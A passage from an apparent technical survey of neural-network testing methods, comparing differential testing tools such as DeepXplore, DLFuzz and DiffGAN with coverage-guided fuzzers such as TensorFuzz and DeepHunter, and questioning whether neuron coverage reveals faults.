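5. Add the gradient, multiplied by a step size s, to the input.
6. If the chosen network now gives a different label from the others, save the input, record which neurons it activates, and go on to the next seed. Otherwise return to step 3.

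The program cycles through the seeds until the saved inputs reach the coverage the tester asked for. It leaves a seed as soon as it finds a difference, so each pass produces at most one per seed.

DeepXplore has no perturbation budget. It compares networks on the same changed image and doesn't rely on a label copied from the original, so it can make changes that anyone would notice.

Pei and colleagues combine the two aims because, they argue, raising coverage alone may trigger few errors, while maximising disagreement alone may find the same error repeatedly. They ran the search on 2,000 digits three times with the coverage term and three times without it. The term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of differences by 10–14%, for example from 871 to 776, but "diversity" rose in all three comparisons, once from 238 to 283.

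Pei and colleagues measured diversity as the average L1 distance (the sum of absolute pixel changes) between each new image and its seed, so a set of images that had all changed a great deal in the same way would get a high score. Their experiment shows that the coverage term leads to larger changes, but it doesn't show that the errors have more varied causes.

### Constraints in place of a budget

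DeepXplore limits the kind of change instead of its size. Because the seed is valid, DeepXplore only has to keep it valid at each step, which it does by editing the gradient before applying it.

Pei and colleagues wrote three such rules for images. The lighting rule requires every pixel to change by the same amount, and the average gradient determines whether the image gets brighter or darker. The second rule lets the program change only the pixels inside one rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the camera's view. The third imitates dirt on the lens by letting the program only darken pixels, and only in several tiny squares.

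The lighting rule makes the search much less efficient. With the earlier four-pixel gradient, (3, −2, 1, −4), moving every pixel by 0.04 in the direction of its own slope gained about 0.4. Under the lighting rule, all four pixels get darker by 0.04 because the average slope is −0.5. The gain is only 0.04 × (−3 + 2 − 1 + 4) = 0.08, so a lighting change must be about five times as large to have the same effect.

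These tools can find failures that could happen on a road. For example, a network based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 steering system correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right, towards the guardrail, when given a slightly darker version of the same picture.

Changes to malware files follow different rules, because a changed file still has to work. An Android app comes with a manifest, a file that lists its components and the permissions it requests. Pei and colleagues' detectors represent each app as a list of ones and zeros, where a one means the app has a particular feature. DeepXplore may change only the manifest features, and only from zero to one, because removing a permission could break the app, while an extra entry leaves its functions intact. In one example, the changes that made a detector classify a malicious app as harmless included three added manifest entries, one of them for Bluetooth.

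### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested three networks for each of five tasks, starting from 2,000 random test inputs per run. They applied only the lighting rule to the images in these runs.

| Task | Networks | Differences found |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
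| Steering a car | Three variants of DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| Malicious PDF files | Three detectors | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Malicious Android apps | Three detectors | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

Each seed can produce at most one difference per pass, so a count of 2,000 means that every seed produced one. Across all 15 networks, the search succeeded about four times in five, even though the digit classifiers, for instance, were at least 98% accurate on ordinary test images. These results show that a guided search can usually find a disagreement, but they do not measure how often disagreements occur in normal use.

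On a laptop with a graphics card, the search found the first difference in about 0.2 seconds for digits and 1 second for ImageNet with the best step size. Android apps took 7.65 seconds. Step size made a large difference on ImageNet, where the search took 9.3 seconds at s = 0.01, 1.06 seconds at s = 10 and 6.7 seconds at s = 100.

DeepXplore has more trouble finding differences between networks that are nearly the same. Pei and colleagues trained LeNet-1 on 60,000 digits, made slightly different versions of it, and counted the steps needed to find a first difference, averaged over 100 seeds. A version trained on 10,000 fewer images took 257 steps, and one trained on 100 fewer took 616. When the training sets differed by a single image, the search found no difference within its limit of 1,000 steps. Changing the design made the networks much easier to tell apart. A version with one extra filter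 (a small group of weights that the network slides across the image) in each layer took only 70 steps.

A failed search can therefore mean either that the networks handle all the nearby inputs correctly or that they are so similar that they make the same mistakes.

### DLFuzz sets a network against itself

Finding a second network for the same task can be hard, and running it takes extra computation. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) needs only the network being tested. It records the network's label for an image, changes the image slightly, and treats a different label as an error. The original prediction serves as the oracle, so nobody has to know whether it was right.

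The objective resembles DeepXplore's, with rival classes in place of rival networks:

(c₁ + … + cₖ) − c + λ·(n₁ + … + nₘ)

Here c is the score of the original class, c₁ to cₖ are the scores of the k classes ranked just below it, and n₁ to nₘ are the outputs of m selected neurons. By default k is 4 and m is 10.

Suppose a network with three classes gives an image scores of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. With k = 2, and leaving out the neuron term, the objective is 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.20. A small change to the image moves the scores to 0.42, 0.45 and 0.13. The objective rises to 0.45 + 0.13 − 0.42 = 0.16, and the label changes to the second class.

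But the objective can rise further without changing the label. Scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.40 = +0.20, even though the first class still has the highest score. This happens because the formula adds the rivals' scores together, while the label changes only when a single rival overtakes the original class. With the default of four rivals, the objective can rise even higher: 0.24 for the original class and 0.19 for each rival gives +0.52 with the label unchanged. Carlini and Wagner's formula avoids this by using only the highest rival score. DLFuzz's objective is only a proxy that guides the search, so the program has to check the label after every change.

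Where DeepXplore moves on after one success, DLFuzz keeps a list of seeds for each original image, in the manner of a fuzzer:

1. Start the list with the original image x.
2. Take the first seed off the list, select the neurons to activate, and compute the gradient of the objective at that seed.
3. Turn the gradient into a small change, for example by keeping only its signs, and apply it.
4. If the new image raises neuron coverage by enough and its L2 distance from x is below 0.02, add it to the list.
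5. If the label has changed, save the new image as adversarial and finish with this seed. Otherwise repeat from step 3, up to a set number of times (three by default).
6. Return to step 2 until the list is empty.

DLFuzz can produce several adversarial images from one photograph. If the second change to a seed activates new neurons without changing the label, DLFuzz adds the result to its list of seeds and later starts a new search from it. New neurons get harder to find as testing goes on, so DLFuzz gradually lowers the increase in coverage it requires to add an image.

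The limit of 0.02 only decides which images become seeds. It is not a perturbation budget, because the loop never discards an adversarial image for exceeding it. On two of the digit classifiers, the adversarial images had average distances of about 0.28 and 0.27, more than thirteen times the limit. On the ImageNet networks, the averages were between 0.010 and 0.017.

Guo and colleagues offer four ways of selecting the neurons:

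- those that past tests activated often;
- those that past tests activated rarely;
- those with the largest weights, on the assumption that they influence other neurons most;
- those whose output is close to the activation threshold, because a small push is enough to switch them on or off.

The first two rules for picking neurons are opposites, and Guo and colleagues justify both by the same analogy, that software defects tend to occur in code that runs either very often or very seldom. When they tried all four rules on two networks, the first did slightly better and the others were about level. The first two gave nearly the same coverage, which suggests that the reasons given for the rules don't explain much of the result. All four did better than DeepXplore, which picks one inactive neuron at random.

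### Is DLFuzz better than DeepXplore?

Guo and colleagues ran both tools on the six image classifiers that Pei and colleagues had used, with 20 random images for each network. On average, they report, DLFuzz produced 339% more adversarial inputs with changes that were 90% smaller. It also reached 2.9% higher neuron coverage and took 20% less time per adversarial input. The averages hide large differences between the networks, above all in time:

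| Network | Neurons | DeepXplore, seconds per adversarial input | DLFuzz, seconds per adversarial input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 52 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| LeNet-4 | 148 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| LeNet-5 | 268 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| VGG-16 | 14,888 | 10.47 | 3.45 |
| VGG-19 | 16,168 | 10.47 | 3.66 |
| ResNet50 | 94,056 | 10.47 | 16.70 |

DeepXplore has one figure per dataset because it tests the three networks together. DLFuzz was about three times as fast as DeepXplore on the two VGG networks but 59% slower on ResNet50, where selecting from 94,056 neurons took up the time. If selection time keeps growing with network size, DLFuzz will be slow on much larger networks.

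The number of adversarial inputs is a poor basis for comparison. The results ranged from 47 for DLFuzz and 20 for DeepXplore to 89 for DLFuzz and 13 for DeepXplore. But DeepXplore's loop can find at most 20 differences from 20 seeds in one pass, while DLFuzz keeps collecting variants of the same image after its first success. Pei and colleagues had already warned against such counts for images, because slightly changing one image can produce many failures with a single cause.

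The distances are also hard to compare. On digit classifiers, the average was 8.26 for DeepXplore and 0.28 for DLFuzz (on LeNet-1). Much of this gap comes from DeepXplore's lighting rule, which makes large changes by design. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 produces an L2 distance of 28 × 0.3 = 8.4, and most people could still read the digit. DLFuzz needs small changes because its oracle depends on the picture still showing the same thing. DeepXplore didn't aim for small distances, so a large one isn't a flaw. The gap was much narrower on ImageNet, at 0.082 for DeepXplore and 0.010 to 0.017 for DLFuzz.

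Twenty images per network is also very few, since a single image changes a success rate by five percentage points. The lead in coverage, which ranges from 1.1% to 5.6% across networks, could easily vary with the choice of images.

A comparison with ordinary attacks would have been more useful. If λ is zero, DLFuzz is an untargeted gradient attack with an unusual loss and a list of seeds that depends on coverage. Guo and colleagues did not run FGSM or PGD on the same images, so we can't tell from their results how much the neurons help find wrong labels. DLFuzz's demonstrated advantages are practical. It needs one network instead of three, and its changes are much harder to see.

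### What does a disagreement prove?

If two classifiers label the same image differently, and the image has exactly one correct label, at least one classifier is wrong, no matter how the image was produced or how much it was changed. This argument fails only when the image has no single correct label, for example because the search has turned a digit into a grey smear.

DLFuzz compares answers to an image and a changed copy, so the method also depends on the change preserving the picture's meaning. Otherwise, both answers could be right even when they differ. Guo and colleagues looked through all 366 adversarial inputs that the tool produced and found none whose meaning had changed.

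Even then, the network's first answer may be the wrong one. Suppose a network misreads a 7 as a 1, then reads it correctly after a tiny change. DLFuzz saves the changed image as adversarial, even though the network classified it correctly. The pair still shows a tester that the network is unstable there, because the answer should have stayed the same. But adding the changed image to the training data with the network's first answer as its label would teach the network that a 7 is a 1.

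With three or more networks, a majority vote can suggest which one is wrong. Pei and colleagues used such votes to label their inputs automatically for retraining. The votes are not fully independent, because the search pushes one network away from the seed's original label while keeping the others on it. The majority label is therefore in effect the seed's label, which is correct if all the networks were right about the seed and the change has not altered what the picture shows. The DeepXplore and DLFuzz teams both report small gains in accuracy from retraining, up to 3% for DeepXplore and 1.8% for DLFuzz.

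Differential testing misses any error that all the networks share. DeepXplore starts from seeds on which the networks agree, and if they agree on a wrong answer and keep agreeing, it reports nothing. Pei and colleagues consider this a minor problem, arguing that developers mostly build and train their networks independently, so the networks are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

That seems too optimistic. In their own experiments, the three networks for each task learned from the same dataset. Szegedy and colleagues' transfer results suggest that even networks trained on different digits often fail together, and testers who rely on disagreement will miss those failures. DLFuzz misses similar failures, because a network passes its test if it misreads an image the same way before and after the change.

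### Comparing two versions of one network

Differential testing is better justified when one network is supposed to behave like the other. Developers often compress a network to run it on a phone, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits (quantisation) or deleting some of them (pruning). The compressed copy usually has about the same accuracy as the original, but it may get different images wrong.

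*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) defines a deviated behaviour as a case where the compressed network's prediction differs from the original's. It shows digits on which LeNet-4 and its quantised copy disagree. If the copy must match the original, every disagreement is a counterexample, whatever the image shows and whichever network is right. The original network is a complete oracle for that requirement, but it can't be used to determine whether a deviation makes the product worse, because the compressed copy may have corrected an error.

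Two versions of one network are also the hardest case for DeepXplore, as the experiments with LeNet-1 showed. The gradients may be unavailable too, because common software for running compressed networks returns only the output, not the calculations in between.

Ordinary adversarial examples are little help in making similar networks disagree. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier researchers tried 10,000 adversarial digits on two versions of a network, and only 18 produced a disagreement. Transfer would explain this, since an image that fools the original will usually fool a close copy in the same way.

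Several tools therefore search for disagreements directly, using only the outputs. DFlare, the tool from the 2021 paper, repeatedly changes a seed image until the two networks disagree. It favours changes that widen the gap between the networks' probabilities or produce new combinations of outputs. DiffChaser evolves a population of images by mutating and recombining them. DRFuzz looks for regressions, which are inputs that a network classified correctly before an update but gets wrong afterwards. This is a stricter criterion than disagreement because it requires knowing the correct label.

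Comparing versions can also help trace a fault to its source. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on normal digits and another on digits with 30% of the 9s relabelled as 1s. They used DeepXplore to generate images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then searched the training set for the most similar images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. However, the method needed a network trained on clean data, and a developer who had one would have little need to find the bad labels.

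### DiffGAN searches without gradients or seeds

DFlare, DiffChaser and DRFuzz modify existing images, whereas DiffGAN generates new ones. Aghababaeyan and colleagues built DiffGAN to help developers choose between networks of similar accuracy. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. DiffGAN searches over the generator's input, a list of 100 numbers, and needs only the output probabilities of the two networks under test.

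The search imitates evolution. It starts with 100 random lists and forms new ones by blending pairs (for instance, three quarters of one and one quarter of another) and by adding random noise. Both networks classify the image that each list produces. The program saves every image on which they disagree, keeps the most promising lists, and repeats until time runs out.

Two scores decide which lists survive. The first is the Euclidean distance between the two networks' probabilities, plus 1 if their labels differ. This bonus corrects a flaw much like the one in DLFuzz's objective. Suppose the networks give an image probabilities of (0.90, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.40) for the classes "cat" and "dog". The distance is 0.42, and both networks label the image "cat". For a second image, the probabilities are (0.65, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.65). The distance is the same, but the labels differ, so the second image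 scores 1.42 and the first only 0.42. Disagreements always score higher than agreements because two sets of probabilities with the same top class are at most 1 apart.

The second score rewards images that look different from the disagreements already found. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested the scores separately and together on networks for CIFAR-10. In an hour, with one pair of networks, a search using only the first score found 109,146 disagreements, many of them near-copies. A search using only the second found 14,538 varied ones, and a search using both found 80,700 that were nearly as varied. DeepXplore's coverage term also led to fewer but more varied differences, but the evidence for variety is better here because the researchers measured it across the whole set of images.

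Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared DiffGAN with DRFuzz on eight pairs of networks, four for digits and four for CIFAR-10, and gave both tools one, two or three hours. DiffGAN found about four times as many disagreements as DRFuzz on average, with ratios from about 1.5 for some digit networks to nearly 9 for one CIFAR-10 pair. DRFuzz was at some disadvantage because its designers built it to find regressions, and the team adapted it to save every disagreement. Human judges rejected between 9% and 20% of a sample of DiffGAN's digits, and a larger share of its CIFAR-10 pictures, because they showed nothing recognisable.

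A professional labelling company then supplied correct labels for some of the digits, which made it possible to check which network was right when the two disagreed. Among 1,000 valid DiffGAN images for each pair of digit networks, both networks were wrong on 10% to 14%. The network with the higher test accuracy was right on 59% to 74%, so a developer who trusted it whenever the two disagreed would have been wrong 26% to 41% of the time.

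Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the labelled images to train a third model that predicts which of the two networks to trust for a given digit. When exactly one network was right, the model picked it 79% to 87% of the time, compared with 70% to 78% after training on DRFuzz's images instead.

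## How does a coverage-guided fuzzer search for failures?

DLFuzz took the idea of a growing seed list from coverage-guided fuzzing, which keeps mutated inputs that produce new behaviour even if they haven't caused a failure. Other tools base their whole search on this method, usually mutating inputs at random instead of using gradients. They differ in how they measure novelty.

### The loop

The tools share one loop:

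1. Choose a seed from the list.
2. Mutate it, for example by brightening or rotating the image.
3. Run the network on the result.
4. Check the output against an oracle, usually the rule that the label should not change. If the check fails, save the image as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, measure how far the network's activity differs from its activity on earlier inputs.
6. Add the image to the list if the difference is large enough, and discard it if not.
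7. Repeat until time runs out.

Suppose the seed is a handwritten 7, and earlier inputs have activated six of the network's ten neurons. In round one, the fuzzer brightens the 7. The network still labels it 7, but a seventh neuron activates for the first time, so the bright copy joins the list. In round two, the fuzzer picks the bright copy and adds some noise. The label stays the same and no new neuron activates, so the fuzzer discards the result. In round three, it picks the bright copy again and rotates it by 15 degrees. The network now labels it 1, so the fuzzer saves the image as a failure.

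The rotation might have done nothing to the original 7. If one mutation in a hundred brightens the image in the right way, and one in a hundred then rotates it in the right way, a search that must make both changes at once needs about 10,000 tries. A fuzzer that keeps the brightened copy and mutates it further needs about 200.

That saving depends on the novelty measure. If the brightening activates no new neuron, the fuzzer discards the bright copy and has to start again from the original. If almost any change counts as new, the list fills up with near-copies. Novelty is also a weaker guide than a gradient, because it doesn't show which change makes a wrong label more likely.

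### TensorFuzz

Odena and Goodfellow (2018) applied this loop to neural networks in *TensorFuzz*, as far as they knew for the first time. They thought neuron coverage was too easy to satisfy because other researchers had found that 25 random digits activate nearly all the neurons in a digit classifier, after which hardly any input can count as new.

TensorFuzz instead treats the outputs of a layer, often the last or the one before it, as a point in space. An input counts as new if its point is further than a set distance from the nearest stored point. Suppose the layer has two outputs, the stored points are (1, 4) and (5, 2), and the threshold is 1. An input at (1.3, 4.4) is only 0.5 from the nearest stored point, so the fuzzer discards it. An input at (5, 5) is 3 away, so the fuzzer adds it to the stored points. With this measure, the fuzzer can detect new combinations of activity, which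 neuron coverage misses if each neuron has already been active on its own.

Odena and Goodfellow first looked for numerical errors. A computer returns "not a number" (NaN) for undefined operations such as zero times infinity. A carelessly written loss can produce NaN if the program rounds a wrong class's probability down to 0, because the logarithm is then minus infinity and is multiplied by that class's weight of 0. Odena and Goodfellow deliberately trained a digit classifier with a similarly unsafe loss. It reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the dataset caused an error. TensorFuzz found a failing image in all ten runs, while a random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

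They argue that gradients might not help here, because no ordinary number is closer to NaN than another, so the search has no obvious quantity to increase. A tester who already knew about the flaw could use a gradient to push the probability towards zero, but would then have no need to search.

The second experiment compared a digit classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a copy reduced to 16 bits. Both gave the same classification for each of the 10,000 test images. The fuzzer could change each pixel by up to 0.4, and it found a disagreement for about 70% of the images it tried. Random search found none with the same number of mutations. A change of 0.4 is large if pixels run from 0 to 1, but that matters little if the copy is supposed to match the original on every input. Random search is a weak baseline, and Odena and Goodfellow did not try following the gradient of the difference between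 the two networks.

They also fuzzed a small language model that had learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The fuzzer added, deleted or replaced single characters in the opening text and looked for continuations containing any of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours it found continuations containing six of the words, and random search found one.

TensorFuzz is much more likely to choose a recently added image as its seed. An image's chance of being chosen falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each unit of time since it joined the list. If one image joins per unit of time, the newest has a 63% chance of being chosen next, and one ten units older has about a 0.003% chance. Odena and Goodfellow found this faster than giving every image an equal chance, but it can leave most of the original images unused.

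### DeepHunter

Random noise can't rotate an object or move it across the picture. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) gave the fuzzer eight transformations that might occur in real photographs. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation).

A long chain of mutations can make an image unrecognisable, even if each step is harmless. DeepHunter therefore allows only one geometric change per image, within a preset range. It limits changes to pixel values with two constants, α and β. If fewer than a fraction α of the pixels have changed, they may change by any amount. Otherwise, each pixel must change by less than β times the full range. With α at 2% and β at 20%, a mutant of a 784-pixel digit may have up to 15 pixels changed by any amount, or any number of pixels changed by less than 51 on the 0–255 scale.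 After a rotation, DeepHunter measures these changes from a rotated image, because comparing pixels with the upright original would be meaningless.

DeepHunter handles images in batches and favours batches it has rarely used. A batch's selection weight starts at 1 and falls linearly with each use until it reaches a minimum. If the weight falls by 0.05 per use and the minimum is 0.1, the weight is 0.5 after ten uses and stays at 0.1 after 18. Within a batch, images that are still far from the limits on pixel changes receive more mutations.

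Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter for 24 hours on each of seven networks with each of six novelty measures. Most runs found thousands of failures, but the run guided by neuron coverage on ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 classifier, found none. The other five measures led to between 6,100 and 7,900 failures on the same network. The neuron-coverage run stopped finding images that counted as new after 24 batches. From then on, every mutant was a single change away from an image already on the list, and a single mild change rarely fooled the network. This run shows how much the fuzzer depends on accumulating changes over several rounds.

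In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xie, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing seeds. They started from 500 digits, ran 2,000 iterations on LeNet-4 and used neuron coverage as the novelty measure. DeepHunter's rule found 2,096 errors, TensorFuzz's found 680, and a search with no coverage guidance found 390. Choosing seeds uniformly at random found 2,030, almost as many as DeepHunter's rule, so most of DeepHunter's advantage over TensorFuzz in this test came from not favouring recent images. *DeepHunter* (2019), a later conference paper on the tool, also concludes that diversity matters more than recency in choosing seeds.

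### Running many specifications at once

The label rule is only one possible oracle. *TensorFuzz* (Odena, Olsson and colleagues, 2019) combines fuzzing with property-based testing, in which a tester states a general rule and a program looks for inputs that break it. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) builds such rules into the network, starting from formal specifications such as those written for the verification competition.

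One layer is added in front of the network and another behind it. The front layer stores a lower and an upper limit for every pixel and replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit. The rear layer checks whether the output satisfies the property being tested. For robustness, it subtracts the highest rival score from the correct class's score and reports a violation if the result is zero or negative. Neither layer is trained, and the network's weights do not change.

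With this arrangement, a graphics card can handle many specifications in one pass. For 100 specifications of the same network, the program stacks 100 images, each with its own limits, and gets 100 verdicts back. It also mutates the images and records their coverage as a single block.

The limits also determine the size of the mutations. Suppose one pixel may vary between 0.40 and 0.60 and another only between 0.50 and 0.52. If the program sets each step to a tenth of the pixel's range, the steps are 0.02 and 0.002, and crossing either range takes ten steps. Zhang and Sui call this version anisotropic. Their isotropic version uses the same step for all pixels, based on the average range. In this example, a tenth of the average range is 0.011, so crossing the wide range takes about 18 steps, but a single step covers more than half of the narrow one.

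In each round, the program picks one kind of mutation at random and applies it to the whole batch. It uses gradient steps (FGSM or PGD) 50% of the time, adds random noise 30% of the time, and moves every pixel up or down by a fixed amount 20% of the time.

Zhang and Sui tested six networks on more than 400 specifications for traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet). The table compares their anisotropic version with a fuzzer that processes one input at a time.

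| Benchmark | Specifications | Inputs per second, one at a time | Inputs per second, batch | Violations, one at a time | Violations, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | About 44 | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 199 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 199 | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

The batch fuzzer processed 5 to 40 times as many inputs per second as the slower fuzzer. It found about four times as many violations on two of the benchmarks and 1.5 times as many on TinyImageNet, even though it had only 60 seconds for all of a network's specifications and the slower fuzzer had 60 seconds for each.

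Zhang and Sui wrote the slower fuzzer themselves, with a batch size of one and a fixed step, to represent the design that they attribute to DeepHunter. They say that DeepHunter has no official open-source implementation, although Xie and colleagues' tool paper gives an address for the source code. But DeepHunter and TensorFuzz both already ran mutated images through the network in batches, so the 40-fold figure measures the gain from batching over no batching. The gain over either earlier tool is probably smaller.

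The violation counts need care as well. The 75,208 violations on traffic signs average about 1,700 per specification, though one is enough to disprove a specification. The program puts failed inputs back on the list and gives them ten times the weight of inputs that only raised coverage, so it spends much of its time producing variations on failures it has already found. (DeepHunter sets failures aside instead.) Another table in the paper implies that the slower fuzzer had found about 40,600 violations on traffic signs after an hour, not 19,229, which would reduce the ratio between the two fuzzers' counts from 3.9 to 1.9.

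The batch fuzzer found its first violation within 1.2 seconds on every benchmark. The slower fuzzer's first violation was recorded at between 60.12 and 60.18 seconds on all three, which Zhang and Sui attribute to low throughput. It seems more likely that the program recorded violations only after the minute allotted to the first specification ended, since three networks that run at different speeds would probably not reach their first failure at almost the same time.

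Nearly all the measured gain comes from batching. At the default setting, the isotropic version and the anisotropic version, which uses a separate step for each pixel, did not differ significantly in repeated runs with equal batch sizes. The anisotropic version did better on TinyImageNet when the steps were very small. At 5% of the range, for example, it found 38% more violations. Larger batches left less time for each specification, so the number of violations per specification fell as the batch grew from 10 to 50 and then to 99 or more.

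### Seeds and running time

Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, studied how the rule for picking seeds and the measure of novelty affect a fuzzer. They tested 84 configurations, combining three seed rules and seven novelty measures with four datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, German traffic signs and the CIFAR-100 photographs. Every run started from all the test images that the network classified correctly and lasted up to 15,000 iterations.

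They measured the share of original images from which the fuzzer produced at least one failure. This share averaged 6.99% with TensorFuzz's rule and 64.61% with DeepHunter's. Their version of TensorFuzz's rule picks at random from six candidates, five of which are the newest on the list, so the search keeps returning to descendants of the same few images. DeepHunter's rule gives less weight to images the fuzzer has used often, but it counts every descendant separately, so an original with many descendants can still take up much of the search.

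Vekariya and colleagues' own rule, Equalized Sampling, counts uses by original image and skips any original whose count has passed 100. It reached 77.58%. Varying the limit from 50 to 250 changed the result by only about one percentage point.

The improvement over DeepHunter varies widely between datasets. On traffic signs the share rose from 65.00% to 83.10%, but on house numbers only from 48.10% to 48.82%. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many house-number images fail to trigger new coverage whichever rule picks them. A simpler reason may be that the fuzzer ran too few iterations to try every seed. The dataset supplied 24,166 seeds, and if each iteration takes one, as their algorithm appears to do, 15,000 iterations can reach at most about 62% of them.

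A high share means that the failures come from more varied originals, not that the fuzzer finds more failures in total. This variety matters most when developers want to retrain on the failures, and networks retrained on those found with TensorFuzz's rule did gain the least robustness.

The novelty measure had little effect on seed use but a very large effect on running time. The fastest measure, latent space class dispersion, took 128 minutes on average. It is the distance between the network's final-layer output for an image and the average output for that image's class in the training data. The fuzzer keeps a mutant if its distance is greater than its parent's. This takes one distance calculation per image, however many neurons the network has.

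Neuron coverage took almost nine times as long, about 18.6 hours on average, because the fuzzer has to inspect every neuron. The slowest measure divides each neuron's normal output range into 1,500 sections and records which of them the tests have reached. It averaged 52.5 hours, and on CIFAR-100 it took six and a half days, compared with 126 minutes for the fastest. These times come from one computer with an older consumer graphics card. Faster hardware would shorten them all, but the simple distance should still be much faster on big networks.

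### When is a gradient attack the better choice?

Rotations and shifts are the clearest case where gradient-based search does badly. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image's width or height. They ran 200 steps of PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss, on the angle and the two shifts. Trying every combination on a grid was much more effective, reducing accuracy from 99% to 26% on handwritten digits, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

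The reason is the shape of the loss. For small pixel changes, Mądry and colleagues found many peaks of nearly equal height, so it hardly matters which one PGD climbs. For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues found many low peaks where the search gets stuck. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search finds the most failures of this kind.

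This result is a reason to try many transformations, but not necessarily to use a fuzzer. With only three numbers to vary, a grid is simpler than a fuzzer and covers the whole range evenly. The grid becomes impractical as the number of transformations grows. Ten settings for each of DeepHunter's eight transformations make 100 million combinations, and testing them all on one original image would take more than two days at 500 transformed images a second. A fuzzer can build up such combinations step by step, but it may miss the worst one.

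Fuzzing also suits blur, fog and rain. These change most of the pixels, often by more than the usual norm limits allow, so Vekariya and colleagues dropped those limits. The software that draws the fog may not supply gradients, but a fuzzer only needs to run it and check the result.

A fuzzer can work without access to gradients, for example on a compressed network running on a phone. It may still need access to the network's internal activity, because neuron coverage can't be calculated from the label alone. TensorFuzz's distance measure is easier to use here because it can work with the final scores, if the network returns them.

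A gradient attack usually needs much less computation than a fuzzer to find failures caused by small changes to individual pixels. An ImageNet picture with 224 × 224 pixels and three colours has 150,528 values to change. According to Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about weighted sums, a change that follows the gradient moves the score about 388 times as far as random noise of the same L∞ size. FGSM finds that direction in one step, and a fuzzer that relies on random noise is unlikely ever to find it.

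Zhang and Sui's fuzzer gets around this by using gradient steps for half of its mutations. All three versions they compared use these steps, and they did not run PGD alone in batches of the same size. Their specifications are about whether small pixel changes can alter a label, the problem PGD was designed for. So their results don't show whether the seed list and coverage measure found any violations that PGD alone would have missed.

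## Does raising neuron coverage reveal more faults?

The case for neuron coverage is an analogy with code coverage. A network's learned rules are in its weights, so its tests should activate every neuron, just as tests of ordinary software should run every line. As evidence, Pei and colleagues reported that ten random inputs executed all of a network's code but activated no more than 34% of its neurons, and that more varied inputs activated more neurons. Neither result shows that activating more neurons exposes more faults.

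### How far does the analogy hold?

The analogy works for neurons that no test activates. In a ReLU network, such a neuron outputs zero on every test. The weights on its outgoing connections therefore never affect a result, and a mistake in them would go unnoticed.

Neuron coverage is a much weaker guide for neurons that some test has activated, because one activation above a threshold reveals little about how a neuron behaves at other strengths or alongside other neurons. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out that standard attacks barely change neuron coverage, so a network can evidently go from a right answer to a wrong one without activating many new neurons. They add that even in ordinary software, code coverage may not correlate with the number of bugs a test suite finds.

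Some researchers also assume that attacks exploit neurons that were rarely active during training. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) tested this in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*. They measured how evenly each neuron's outputs were spread over its range, and used gradients to change images so that the spread became more even. On an ordinary classifier of house numbers, this "coverage attack" reduced accuracy only from 95% to 92%, while PGD reduced it to 24%. When they added the coverage objective to PGD, accuracy was 90%. This result is less informative because they gave coverage a weight of 100, which may have outweighed the loss. But the coverage attack alone had no competing objective, and it still caused few errors.

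One of their results does favour coverage. Rewarding it during training raised accuracy under PGD attacks from 24% to 47%. However, training on PGD examples gave 88%, and adding the coverage reward to that training lowered accuracy to 65%.

### Finer measures

A neuron counts as covered after a single activation, so a test suite can reach high neuron coverage quickly. Researchers have proposed several measures that are harder to satisfy. The first three below come from DeepGauge (Ma et al., 2018).

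- K-multisection coverage takes the range of outputs that each neuron had on the training data, divides it into k equal sections, and counts the share of sections that the tests reach. If the range is 0 to 10 and k is 5, outputs of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of the five sections, so coverage is 40%.
- Boundary coverage counts outputs outside that range. Each neuron has one region below its training minimum and one above its maximum, so four neurons have eight regions. A test that pushes one neuron above its maximum covers one region, or 12.5%. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper regions, so the same test scores 25%.
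- Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer at least once. Suppose k is 2, and a layer outputs (2, 9, 4, 7) for one image and (1, 8, 6, 3) for another. The second, third and fourth neurons have each been in the top two, so coverage is 75%.
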